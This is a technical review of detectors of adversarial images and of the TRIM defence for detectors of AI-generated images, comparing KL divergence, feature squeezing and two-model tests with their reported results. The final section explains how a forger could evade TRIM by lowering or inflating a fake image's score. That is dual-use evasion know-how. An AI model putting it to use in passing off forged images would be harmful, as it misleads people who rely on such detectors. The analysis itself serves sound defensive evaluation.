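When a transformation changes the margin only slightly, the KL divergence depends strongly on the starting margin. A fall of 0.5 in the margin produces a KL divergence over 4,000 times larger at the boundary than at a margin of 10, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. For such small changes, a KL detector partly duplicates an entropy detector, since both react most strongly to images near a decision boundary.

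The approximation fails when the transformation changes the label of a confident prediction. At a starting margin of 10, it gives 0.0038, but the true value is 3.05. When the first prediction is confident, KL divergence is close to the negative logarithm of the probability of the originally predicted label after the transformation. If the transformation undoes the attack, the divergence is therefore large no matter how confident the wrong prediction was. This is an advantage over a single entropy score, which an attacker can change just by raising kappa.

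The advantage disappears if the image keeps its wrong label after the transformation. If the wrong label's margin is 10 before a flip and 9.5 afterwards, the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.0000068, which makes the image look more stable than most clean images.

### KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance

The L1 distance between two predictions is Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|. It ranges from 0 to 2, and reaches 2 when no class has nonzero probability in both predictions. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the introduction's example, blurring the image moved the prediction from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.30, 0.65, 0.05). The L1 distance between these predictions is 1.20 and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 nats. Their KL divergence is 0.80 or 1.08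 nats, depending on the direction.

For small changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL divergence, so the two rank images almost identically. L1 distance gives much less weight than KL divergence to an unlikely class whose probability falls almost to zero. A move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49) and a move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.99999, 0.00001) both have an L1 distance of 0.02, but their KL divergences are 0.0002 and 0.059. For large changes, L1 and Jensen–Shannon level off once the label has clearly changed, while KL divergence keeps growing with the new margin.

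There is little evidence that the choice of measure matters much for transformation tests. Bahat and colleagues state that Jensen–Shannon divergence, squared distance and another standard measure behave similarly to KL divergence, but they give no figures. A threshold rule depends only on how the measure ranks the images, and a large change in the label scores high on all of these measures.

Some recent detectors use more elaborate measures. *KoALA* (2025) describes a detector that makes two classification decisions, one based on KL divergence and one on L0, and flags the input when they disagree. The rationale is that attacks spread over many values tend to disrupt the L0 decision, while attacks concentrated on a few values tend to disrupt the KL decision. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a score that starts from the squared distance between the original label and the probabilities after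 a transformation. It divides this distance by how far the network's hidden features moved, then multiplies by the entropy of the original prediction. The entropy factor raises the score for images near the decision boundary, so the score alone should be less effective against high-kappa attacks, although the full detector also tests the hidden layers separately.

### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

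Bahat and colleagues tested their detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 photographs from the thousand-class ImageNet dataset. The table gives the AUROC at kappa 0 against untargeted C&W, an attack that succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
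| Gamma correction of 0.6 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Zoom by 5% | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |

Taking the average or the maximum over several transformations gave similar results. Bahat and colleagues also raised kappa on ImageNet from 0 to 8, which barely increased the size of the perturbation. The flip test stayed near an AUROC of 1, while the maximum-probability score and the dropout score became much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the other two scores fell to around 0.5 or below as kappa rose. This matches the prediction in the two-class table for an attack that a flip can still undo.

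The test still works on networks trained with flipped images, although one might expect those networks to have learned to ignore flips. Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flips and one without, and found no meaningful difference in detection. Their explanation is that training with flips rewards the network for labelling each version correctly, but doesn't force it to give matching outputs for the two versions of an image it has never seen.

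The flip test was much less useful for detecting ordinary mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.835 on CIFAR-100, against 0.834 for the maximum probability, and 0.852 on ImageNet, against 0.842. An ordinary mistake usually comes from the content of the photograph, which a flip leaves intact. A small network trained on the logits of several transformed copies reached 0.875 on ImageNet, but this detector requires training.

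### Results against attacks that target the detector

For the adaptive test, Bahat and colleagues used a method from Carlini and Wagner. They built a combined classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", which it predicts whenever the KL divergence exceeds the threshold. A targeted C&W attack on this classifier has to make it predict a chosen wrong label instead of "adversarial". The threshold allowed 1% false positives, and the average distortions come from 250 ImageNet images.

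When the attack ignored the detector, 2% of the attacked images passed the flip test, with an average change of 0.75 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. The adaptive attack was far more successful, but its success depended heavily on the softmax temperature.

| Transformation | Temperature | Attacks that got through | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20.15 |
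| Horizontal flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.48 |
| Small shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 | 16.32 |
| Zoom | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 47.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.45 |
| Small shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 | 31.79 |

At the standard temperature, the detector therefore offers almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. At a temperature of around 0.15, 53% to 84% of attacks still got through, but they needed changes that Bahat and colleagues describe as visible to the naked eye.

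The distortion figures are hard to compare with the usual perturbation budgets. An attack within a budget of 8/255 can have a larger average change than any in the table, but the largest changes in the table all exceed 8, as did those of the attack that ignored the detector, at 12.39. C&W minimises the L2 size of the perturbation without limiting the largest change. The experiment therefore can't show whether an attack limited to 8/255 would succeed.

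Bahat and colleagues also ran an untargeted adaptive attack. It evaded the detector with an average change of 1.4 and a largest change of 19.5, which people would not easily notice. This is a serious weakness because the usual definition of an adversarial example counts any wrong label. Bahat and colleagues find the untargeted case less interesting because ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as similar breeds of dog. They don't report how many of the untargeted attacks evaded the detector.

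### Does a low temperature strengthen the defence?

According to Bahat and colleagues, a low temperature makes the attacker's task harder because the divergence then depends on the few highest-ranked classes. This claim has some merit. Suppose an attacked image favours the wrong class by 0.5 logits, and its flipped copy favours the right class by 0.5. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.12 at a temperature of 1 and 4.0 at a temperature of 0.12, so the attacker can no longer hide a disagreement near the boundary.

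These numbers overstate the net gain. Some clean images also change their label when flipped, and their divergences grow at a low temperature too, so the threshold for 1% false positives has to rise. An attacker can also make the model favour the same wrong class by a clear margin on both the image and its flipped copy. The KL divergence is then close to zero at any temperature. A low temperature protects against this attack only if fooling the model on both versions at once takes a large perturbation.

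Some of the measured robustness probably comes from the difficulty of the search. The attack had no fixed limit on distortion, and Bahat and colleagues point out that an unlimited attacker could swap in a photograph of another class. A perfect search would therefore have succeeded every time. When only 53% of attacks succeed, the optimiser has failed to find an existing solution in the other 47%. If the search is difficult, the optimiser may also make larger changes than necessary when it does succeed, which would inflate the average distortion.

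Low temperatures can cause this kind of failure. When the two versions get the same confident label, the divergence is almost flat. When their labels differ, it is up to eight times steeper than at a temperature of 1, which makes it awkward to optimise. Rounding can also remove the gradient altogether. A gap of 13 between two logits becomes 108 after division by 0.12, and in 32-bit arithmetic exp(−108) rounds to zero. Code that takes the logarithm of such a probability returns either infinity or a constant with no gradient. Computing the log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this. Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a model that looked robust only because of the scale of its logits.

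A better test would leave the KL divergence out of the attack's objective. The attacker would require the wrong class to lead by a set margin in both the original and the flipped image, then check the result against the detector. The temperature would not affect this objective. Nobody seems to have re-evaluated the low-temperature detector since, so the bypass rates of 53% to 84% are best read as lower bounds on what an informed attacker can achieve.

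### Feature squeezing

A different way to choose the transformation is to remove detail that the attacker could use. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, use three operations they call squeezers:

- Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For 5 bits, the defender multiplies values between 0 and 1 by 31, rounds them and divides by 31.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 by 2 pixels.
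- Non-local smoothing finds similar patches across a wide area of the image and replaces each patch with their average.

These operations suit different attacks. Rounding each pixel in a digit image to black or white cancels a change of 0.3 to any pixel that was originally below 0.2 or above 0.8. This restored the right label for every digit attacked with the L-infinity version of C&W, but for none attacked with the L0 version, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Median smoothing works better against L0 attacks because it usually removes isolated extreme pixels.

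The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed copy. Its score is the largest L1 distance between the original prediction and any of the others. Xu and colleagues chose L1 as a natural measure and left other measures for future work. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in one half of their data exceeded it, then tested on the other half. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the best combination of squeezers caught. JSMA is an L0 attack that uses gradients to choose which pixels to change.

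| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| C&W, six versions | 91.1–100% | 98.1–100% | 91.5–100% |
| JSMA, two versions | 100% | 83.7–88.5% | not tested |
| All attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The false positive rates on the test halves were 4.0% for MNIST, 4.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.3% for ImageNet. The thresholds differ much more. On MNIST, the threshold was 0.0029, because reducing a digit to black and white barely affects the prediction. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14 and on ImageNet 1.21, more than half of the maximum distance of 2. Squeezing changes the predictions for many clean colour photographs so much that the detector can flag only drastic changes. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit per colour required a threshold of 1.9997, and used alone, that squeezer caught 1.3%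 of attacks.

Xu and colleagues were surprised that the detector did worst against FGSM and BIM, two of the older attacks. They suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can remove. That explanation fits FGSM but not BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed images less than the L-infinity version of C&W did, measured by either the largest change to any pixel or L2 distance, yet the detector missed almost half of the BIM images and caught nearly all the C&W ones.

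Another possible reason is that FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were the only untargeted attacks in the test. They had the three lowest detection rates on both sets of colour photographs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it can end at a class close to the right one, such as another breed of dog, and that label may be more likely to remain after squeezing. If so, detection rates for targeted attacks overstate the method's strength.

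### How feature squeezing failed

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences can add up to a strong one. They attacked an early version of feature squeezing that combined colour-depth reduction with median smoothing. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) had reported detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against fixed C&W attacks.

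He and colleagues attacked the smoothing step by making the median filter part of the model, so that the optimiser could follow gradients through it. Colour rounding has no useful gradient, so they checked after every optimisation step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and restarted the search from several random points. To defeat the combination, they optimised the original and smoothed versions together and kept only images whose L1 score was below the detector's threshold of 0.3076.

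The attack succeeded against the combined detector on every image tested from both datasets. It also succeeded every time against each squeezer alone in the settings below, which are listed with the average L2 size of the perturbations.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour depth, 1 bit (MNIST) or 3 bits (CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
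| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Adding smoothing to colour reduction made almost no difference. On MNIST, fooling the combination required changes 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone, and on CIFAR-10 it appeared to require smaller ones. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, since an image that fools the combination will usually fool its parts. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had an average L1 score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so by the detector's measure they were more normal than clean images.

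He and colleagues got similar results with other combinations. Combining three unrelated detectors, including the density score from Feinman and colleagues, increased the required perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. One reason is that images built to fool one detector often fool another. Images made against either of the other two detectors also fooled the density score at least 92% of the time, but images made against the density score fooled the others only about 20% of the time.

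Xu and colleagues responded by running this attack against their newer MNIST detector, which has a much lower threshold of 0.0029. The success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks, and to 44% and 24% for two kinds of targeted attack. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, at most 1% succeeded. But clipping a finished perturbation is a much weaker test than running an attack that respects the limit from the start. MNIST is also the easiest case for this defence, because its images are already almost black and white. Colour photographs needed thresholds of 1.14 and 1.21, which give an attacker far more room.

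They also tried randomising the cutoff between black and white, which reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, but this required larger and often conspicuous changes.

Later evaluations found that the detector can fail even against attacks that aren't tailored to it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks evaded the combined detector with little visible distortion. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Against PGD, the detector's AUROC was 0.915 at a budget of 1/255 but 0.245 at 8/255, which means that at the larger budget, squeezing usually changed predictions less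 for attacked images than for clean ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to strong adversarial examples being more stable than natural images.

A stronger attack can therefore defeat this kind of test, just as raising kappa defeats a test for high entropy. Bahat and colleagues report that PGD was easy to detect with their transformations, but they give no figures. A flip may disrupt a strong perturbation more than smoothing does, since it moves nearly every pixel change to a new place. However, their published results are for C&W, which minimises the size of its perturbations.

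### Comparing the predictions of two models

A defender can also give the unaltered image to a second classifier and compare the two predictions. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, classes this as an inconsistency method, which relies on the fact that an adversarial example may not fool every network. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early version that checked whether the protected classifier agreed with a network originally used for face recognition, chosen because it is trained differently from an ordinary classifier.

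PID, the detector from Han and colleagues, takes the label y from the protected classifier and looks up the probability g that the second model gives to y. The score is 1 − g, so it is near 0 when the second model gives y a high probability and near 1 when it gives y a low one.

The second model has to differ from the first in a way that keeps the same attack from fooling it. Han and colleagues attacked a VGG19, a convolutional network, and compared several second models. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 helped little because it is also convolutional and was often fooled into the same wrong label. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave the wrong labels the lowest probabilities, so they used one as the default.

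Over ten attack settings, PID had an average AUROC of 0.993 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on ImageNet with ordinarily trained classifiers. With adversarially trained classifiers, it averaged 0.993 and 0.968, while feature squeezing averaged 0.638 and 0.673. However, the tests used only images that the protected classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. In use, the two models would also disagree about many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and the detector would flag those as attacks.

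The choice of score did matter here. Han and colleagues also tried the L1 distance between the two complete predictions. Its average AUROC was 0.990 with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, almost the same as for 1 − g, but only 0.789 with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training makes a classifier less confident, so its probabilities differ from the second model's even on clean images where both predict the same label. The score 1 − g avoids this problem because it uses only the protected classifier's label, not its confidence.

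In an adaptive test, Han and colleagues ran PGD on both models together with a budget of 8/255, pushing them towards the same wrong label. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.985 to 0.581 with an ordinary classifier, and from 0.997 to 0.872 with an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet it fell to 0.793 and 0.860, respectively. With the ordinary classifier, most of the protection on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on the attack targeting only one of the two models. Adversarially training the protected classifier preserved much of the protection when both were attacked.

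PID is only borderline training-free. It leaves the protected classifier unchanged, and its detector has only a threshold to set, but it needs a second classifier that covers the same classes. For ImageNet, Han and colleagues could use a transformer already trained on that dataset, but they had to fine-tune it for CIFAR-10. They also considered CLIP, which matches images to text and can classify images into new classes without further training, though it was slightly less confident on clean images. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2024) describes another borderline method, which uses an existing self-supervised model to compare an image with altered copies of itself. Companion autoencoders, which reconstruct the image before it reaches the classifier, are further from training-free because each dataset usually requires training a new one.

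If the transformer is accurate and resists attacks on the original network, the defender could deploy the transformer instead. An attacker would then target it, and Han and colleagues note that transformers are vulnerable too. Requiring the two models to agree at least forces the attacker to fool both with one perturbation, but the defender must then run two networks on every image.

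## How does a defence that uses both signals correct a detector of AI-generated images?

TRIM, the defence from Zhang and colleagues, protects detectors that label an image "real" or "fake", and it needs no second model. It flags suspicious images by combining an entropy band with a test of how the prediction changes when the image is transformed. Since there are only two labels, TRIM then corrects the detector by outputting the opposite label.

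### Why Zhang and colleagues wanted an alternative to adversarial training

Detectors of AI-generated images are easy to fool. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacked images, found that detectors generally lacked robustness when the attacker could see their gradients, and that high accuracy on unaltered images did not imply greater robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks still work after the kind of processing social media platforms apply to uploads, and that attacks also fooled a commercial detection tool.

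Zhang and colleagues first tried adversarial training. They used the PGD version from Mądry and colleagues and two variants: TRADES, which penalises the KL divergence between the predictions for clean and attacked copies of an image, and RAT, which adds random noise to the weights. Most of the resulting detectors classified about 50% of clean images correctly. With the PGD version, the training loss stayed around 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that gives both classes a probability of one half. Smaller perturbation budgets didn't help. A detector trained at 1/255 still classified only 50.8% of clean images correctly. The same kind of training did not fail this way on photographs of dogs and cats.

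The collapse was not universal. After TRADES training, the detector UnivFD kept a clean accuracy of 95.5% on one dataset but had 0% accuracy under PGD. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) also reports mixed results for two detectors that compare an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Adversarial training reduced DIRE's robust accuracy to near zero but made LaRE² modestly more robust. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) nonetheless calls adversarial training the most effective defence.

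The size of the perturbations doesn't seem to cause the collapse. When Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2026) replaced the adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same amplitude, training converged normally. Their paper, *Adversarial Mixture of Experts Post-Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, is a follow-up that shares four authors with the TRIM paper.

Mavali and colleagues studied another remedy, using an existing robust image encoder in the detector, and found that it partly helps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UnivFD with such an encoder scored about 77% under C&W, but 3.4% under PGD and 2% under AutoAttack. Part of the failure may be because the encoders were adversarially fine-tuned at 2/255 and 4/255, while PGD and AutoAttack had a budget of 8/255.

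TRIM starts from an ordinary detector of AI-generated images. Zhang and colleagues noticed that PGD attacks move an image's hidden features further in these detectors than in a dog-and-cat classifier, and that successful attacks move them much further than failed ones. A defender can't measure this shift without the original image, so TRIM uses entropy and KL divergence as substitutes. The paper supports this substitution with three propositions.

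### The algorithm

With the settings for CNNSpot, a detector that looks for artefacts across the whole image, TRIM works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image and compute the entropy of its prediction.
2. If the entropy is below 10⁻¹⁵ or above 0.1, output the opposite label and stop.
3. Otherwise, blur the image slightly, crop a random part of it, resize the crop and flip it horizontally. Run the detector on the result.
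4. Compute the KL divergence from the original prediction to the new one. If it exceeds 1, output the opposite of the original label. If not, keep the original label.

For two classes, an entropy of 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to a margin of about 38, and an entropy of 0.1 to a margin of about 3.9. The value of 0.1 is surprisingly strict, because a margin of 3.9 means a probability of 98%. So if CNNSpot classifies an image as fake with a probability of 95%, TRIM outputs "real".

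The table follows one fake image through the algorithm, with margins chosen for illustration.

| What the attacker did | First prediction | TRIM's check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fake by 10 | altered copy is fake by 8, KL 0.0002 | fake |
| Pushed far past the boundary | real by 45 | entropy 10⁻¹⁸ | fake |
| Stopped just past the boundary | real by 1 | entropy 0.58 | fake |
| Stopped at a moderate margin | real by 10 | altered copy is fake by 2, KL 2.1 | fake |
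| The same, but the attack survives the alterations | real by 10 | altered copy is real by 8, KL 0.0002 | real |

Only the last attack succeeds. It needs a margin inside the band and a perturbation that still works after the blur, crop and flip.

Zhang and colleagues write that they first tried using the altered copy's label directly, and turned to KL divergence because some attacked images were still misclassified. For CNNSpot, however, the KL step can't correct those images either. When the first prediction is inside the band, a KL divergence above the threshold of 1 means that the original label's probability has fallen below roughly 0.35 in the altered copy (extreme margins aside). The opposite label now has the higher probability, and TRIM outputs it. If the copy still gets the wrong label, the divergence is small and TRIM keeps the mistake. The threshold can protect clean images whose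 label changes only narrowly in the altered copy. This analysis is an inference from the algorithm and its settings, since the paper doesn't compare the two rules.

### Settings for each detector

Of the other three detectors, UnivFD uses features from the image-text model CLIP, NPR uses the relations between neighbouring pixels, and FreqNet uses high-frequency patterns. Blurring and resizing would damage the cues that NPR and FreqNet need, so the only change the defence makes to their images is to flip them.

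| Detector | Entropy band | Same band as margins | KL threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1 | 38 to 3.9 | 1 |
| UnivFD | 10⁻⁶ to 0.6 | 17 to 0.9 | 1 |
| NPR | 10⁻²⁵ to 0.1 | 62 to 3.9 | e⁻¹⁰ if the label is "real", e⁻⁶ if "fake" |
| FreqNet, trained on ProGAN | 10⁻²⁰ to 0.2 | 50 to 2.9 | e⁻⁶ if "real", e⁻² if "fake" |
| FreqNet, trained on GenImage | 10⁻²⁰ to 0.2 | 50 to 2.9 | e⁻⁴ if "real", 1 if "fake" |

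Some of the notation is ambiguous. The paper gives NPR's lower threshold as "1 × e⁻¹⁰", which could mean 0.000045 or, if e stands for a power of ten, 10⁻¹⁰. It gives FreqNet's upper entropy limit as "1 × 5⁻¹", which is 0.2 if taken literally. The authors acknowledge that these values must be set by hand, but consider this easy because clean and attacked images differ so clearly. It is probably harder than they suggest, because the settings depend on the detector, the predicted label and sometimes the training data.

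Because the thresholds are very low, the KL step can also change a label that stays the same after the flip. Suppose NPR labels an image real by a margin of 7, and by 6.5 after the flip. The KL divergence is 0.00014, which exceeds the threshold on either reading, so TRIM outputs "fake". This can correct an attacked image that NPR mislabels both times, but TRIM would also output "fake" for a clean image with the same margins. The rule therefore depends on clean images having much larger margins, and in that respect it works like another entropy limit.

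UnivFD has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it gives a label a probability of 0.72 before the alterations and 0.997 after them, the entropy is just inside the band and the KL divergence is slightly above 1. TRIM then inverts the label because the label's probability rose.

### Results against attacks on the bare detector

Zhang and colleagues tested TRIM on two datasets. The first, which they call ProGAN, contains 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images made by the ProGAN generator. The second is a balanced sample of the same size from GenImage, which combines real ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators.

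The tests of TRIM used six attacks. C&W had a kappa of 10, and the others had a perturbation budget of 8/255. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and StealthDiffusion was designed specifically to fool detectors of AI-generated images. The table gives TRIM's accuracy in per cent.

| Detector and dataset | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | FAB | Square | StealthDiffusion |
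|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 98.9 | 100 | 82.6 | 90.7 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.2 | 100 | 93.9 | 87.6 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 93.5 | 95.1 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 93.5 |
| NPR, ProGAN | 92.2 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 89.6 | 100 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 99.8 |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 85.2 | 100 | 60.3 | 72.0 | 92.4 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
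| FreqNet, GenImage | 85.7 | 83.0 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 61.6 |
| NPR, GenImage | 92.0 | 99.7 | 75.9 | 90.1 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 |

Without a defence, all four detectors scored below 0.5% under PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. With TRIM, the average over the six attacks and four detectors was 91.97% on ProGAN and 83.96% on GenImage. The worst result was 48.03%, for FreqNet on GenImage under AutoAttack, slightly worse than guessing.

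The FAB attack inflates FreqNet's average accuracy with TRIM because it barely affected FreqNet even without a defence. The undefended FreqNet scored 95.8% on ProGAN under FAB, the same as its clean accuracy, and 94.4% on GenImage. Excluding FAB lowers the average with TRIM from 81.1% to 78.6% on ProGAN and from 71.7% to 68.9% on GenImage.

The best alternatives to TRIM were two methods that try to clean the image before classifying it. TPAP averaged 58.1% on ProGAN, and DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, averaged 55.0% on GenImage. TRIM led them by about 34 and 29 points respectively, but these alternatives did little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues claim that TRIM was superior in 46 of 48 combinations of detector, dataset and attack, but their table shows another defence ahead in four.

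The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven. An attack on an adversarially trained detector targets the whole defence, because the defence is in the detector's weights, but the main attacks on TRIM targeted the detector alone and did not account for the entropy band or the KL test.

The C&W results are the most informative because the attack's target margin of 10 lies inside every detector's entropy band. If the attack ends near that margin, only the KL step can catch it. TRIM's accuracy under C&W averaged 86% on ProGAN and 71% on GenImage, well above zero but far from the perfect scores under PGD.

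Zhang and colleagues also tested TRIM on attacked images that they had blurred or compressed as JPEGs, as a website might, but only with CNNSpot on ProGAN. TRIM's accuracy fell as the blurring or compression increased but stayed well above that of the undefended detector.

### Why attacked images can score better than clean ones

On GenImage, CNNSpot with TRIM correctly classified 89.6% of clean images and 100% of images attacked with PGD. The inversion explains why accuracy was higher on the attacked images.

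Let s be the share of attacked images that the bare detector gets wrong. Let d be the share of those that TRIM inverts, and f the share of correctly labelled attacked images that it also inverts. Then

robust accuracy = s × d + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

With two classes, inverting a wrong label always gives the right one. PGD made nearly every label wrong, so s is about 1 and robust accuracy is about d. The formula holds even if the detector can't tell real images from fake ones.

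The attack gives TRIM information about the true label, because PGD uses that label to decide which way to push the image. Suppose CNNSpot already mistakes a fake image for a real one. Since the true label is "fake", PGD pushes the prediction even further towards "real", until the entropy drops below the band. TRIM then inverts the predicted label and gets the right answer, although it would have been wrong without the attack.

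This is clearest in the cross-generator tests, where Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors on ProGAN, kept TRIM's ProGAN thresholds, and tested on images from other generators. APGD is one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD.

| Detector and test images | Clean, with TRIM | PGD, with TRIM | APGD, with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 54.8% | 100% | 71.8% |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 66.4% | 99.4% | 68.9% |
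| FreqNet, GenImage | 64.1% | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| NPR, GenImage | 65.2% | 99.6% | 95.4% |
| CNNSpot, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.4% | 100% | 66.9% |
| UnivFD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.7% | 99.7% | 56.6% |
| FreqNet, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 60.4% | 96.4% | 70.6% |
| NPR, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 66.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |

Zhang and colleagues take TRIM's average robust accuracy of 87.13%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 61%, as a sign that its robustness generalises well to unseen generators. The algorithm suggests a less favourable interpretation. On Stable Diffusion images, CNNSpot without TRIM was right 51.7% of the time, so it could barely tell real from fake. The perfect score under PGD shows that TRIM recognised every attack and that the attacker knew the true labels, but a forger would have no reason to attack an image that already passes as real.

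Every perturbation budget allows an attacker to leave the image unaltered, so worst-case robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. If the measured robust accuracy is higher, the attack was not the worst one available within the budget.

### The two adaptive tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested the full defence against PGD with a budget of 1/255 and C&W at kappa 0, the two attacks they had chosen to evade the entropy band. The table shows accuracy (%) for the entropy band alone and for the full defence.

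| Detector and dataset | PGD, entropy only | PGD, full TRIM | C&W, entropy only | C&W, full TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 34.8 | 92.1 | 4.0 | 90.8 |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 17.2 | 91.2 | 33.5 | 83.8 |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 31.4 | 74.9 | 17.8 | 69.3 |
| NPR, ProGAN | 28.1 | 94.8 | 25.7 | 85.8 |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 13.8 | 73.3 | 22.6 | 81.1 |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 17.9 | 57.8 | 10.0 | 57.8 |
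| FreqNet, GenImage | 38.6 | 74.7 | 34.9 | 82.9 |
| NPR, GenImage | 12.7 | 75.9 | 48.8 | 99.4 |

The KL step raises CNNSpot's average on ProGAN from 19% to 91%, so most of these attacks failed after the blur, crop and flip.

The PGD results also show that the scores at 8/255 are not worst cases. On GenImage, UnivFD with TRIM scored 100% against PGD at 8/255 but only 57.8% at 1/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can also use a perturbation of 1/255, so the system's robust accuracy at 8/255 can't be above 57.8%. The larger attack was less effective because it pushed images so far that their entropy made them detectable.

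The C&W test at kappa 0 is hard to interpret. The entropy band alone reached only 4.0% for CNNSpot on ProGAN, although the attack should leave images near the decision boundary, where CNNSpot's upper entropy limit of 0.1 would catch them. Most images must therefore have ended with margins above 3.9, unless the experiment used other thresholds. The attack also left the undefended UnivFD at 31.3% on ProGAN, while C&W at kappa 10 left it at 0.05%. Kappa 0 sets an easier target, so the attack should succeed at least as often as at kappa 10, and it was probably badly tuned.

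Neither attack was designed to defeat the KL step. A stronger test would optimise the image and its altered copies together, aiming for a moderate margin in favour of the wrong class on all of them. This should be fairly simple with NPR and FreqNet, because the flip isn't random, so the attacker has to fool only the image and its mirror image. Bahat and colleagues ran such an attack on their flip detector at the standard temperature, and it succeeded every time. A margin of 30 would lie well inside NPR's entropy band, and if the flip reduced it by 2, the KL divergence would be about 4 × 10⁻¹³, which is below the threshold on either reading. Zhang and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

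### How an attacker could use the inversion

An ordinary detector has one decision boundary. TRIM's entropy band adds four more, as the settings for CNNSpot show. In the table, the score is the logit for "fake" minus the logit for "real".

| Score | CNNSpot's label | TRIM's label |
|---|---|---|
| Above 38 | fake | real |
| 3.9 to 38 | fake | fake, unless the KL test inverts it |
| 0 to 3.9 | fake | real |
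| −3.9 to 0 | real | fake |
| −38 to −3.9 | real | real, unless the KL test inverts it |
| Below −38 | real | fake |

Suppose a forger has a fake image with a score of 10. To fool CNNSpot alone, the forger must lower the score below 0. To fool CNNSpot with TRIM, the forger only has to lower it to 3, because the entropy then rises above 0.1 and TRIM changes the correct label to "real". The defended system can therefore be easier to fool than the detector alone. TRIM treats any prediction outside the band as the result of a successful attack, so it reverses the label even when the attack has only made the detector less certain of the correct one.

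The forger can also make the detector overconfident. If the attack raises the score above 38, CNNSpot becomes even more certain that the image is fake, and TRIM outputs "real". This requires a larger change in the score, but PGD at 8/255 probably achieves it often, since TRIM recognised all the PGD images on CNNSpot. In both attacks TRIM stops at the entropy step, so the KL test does not protect against them.

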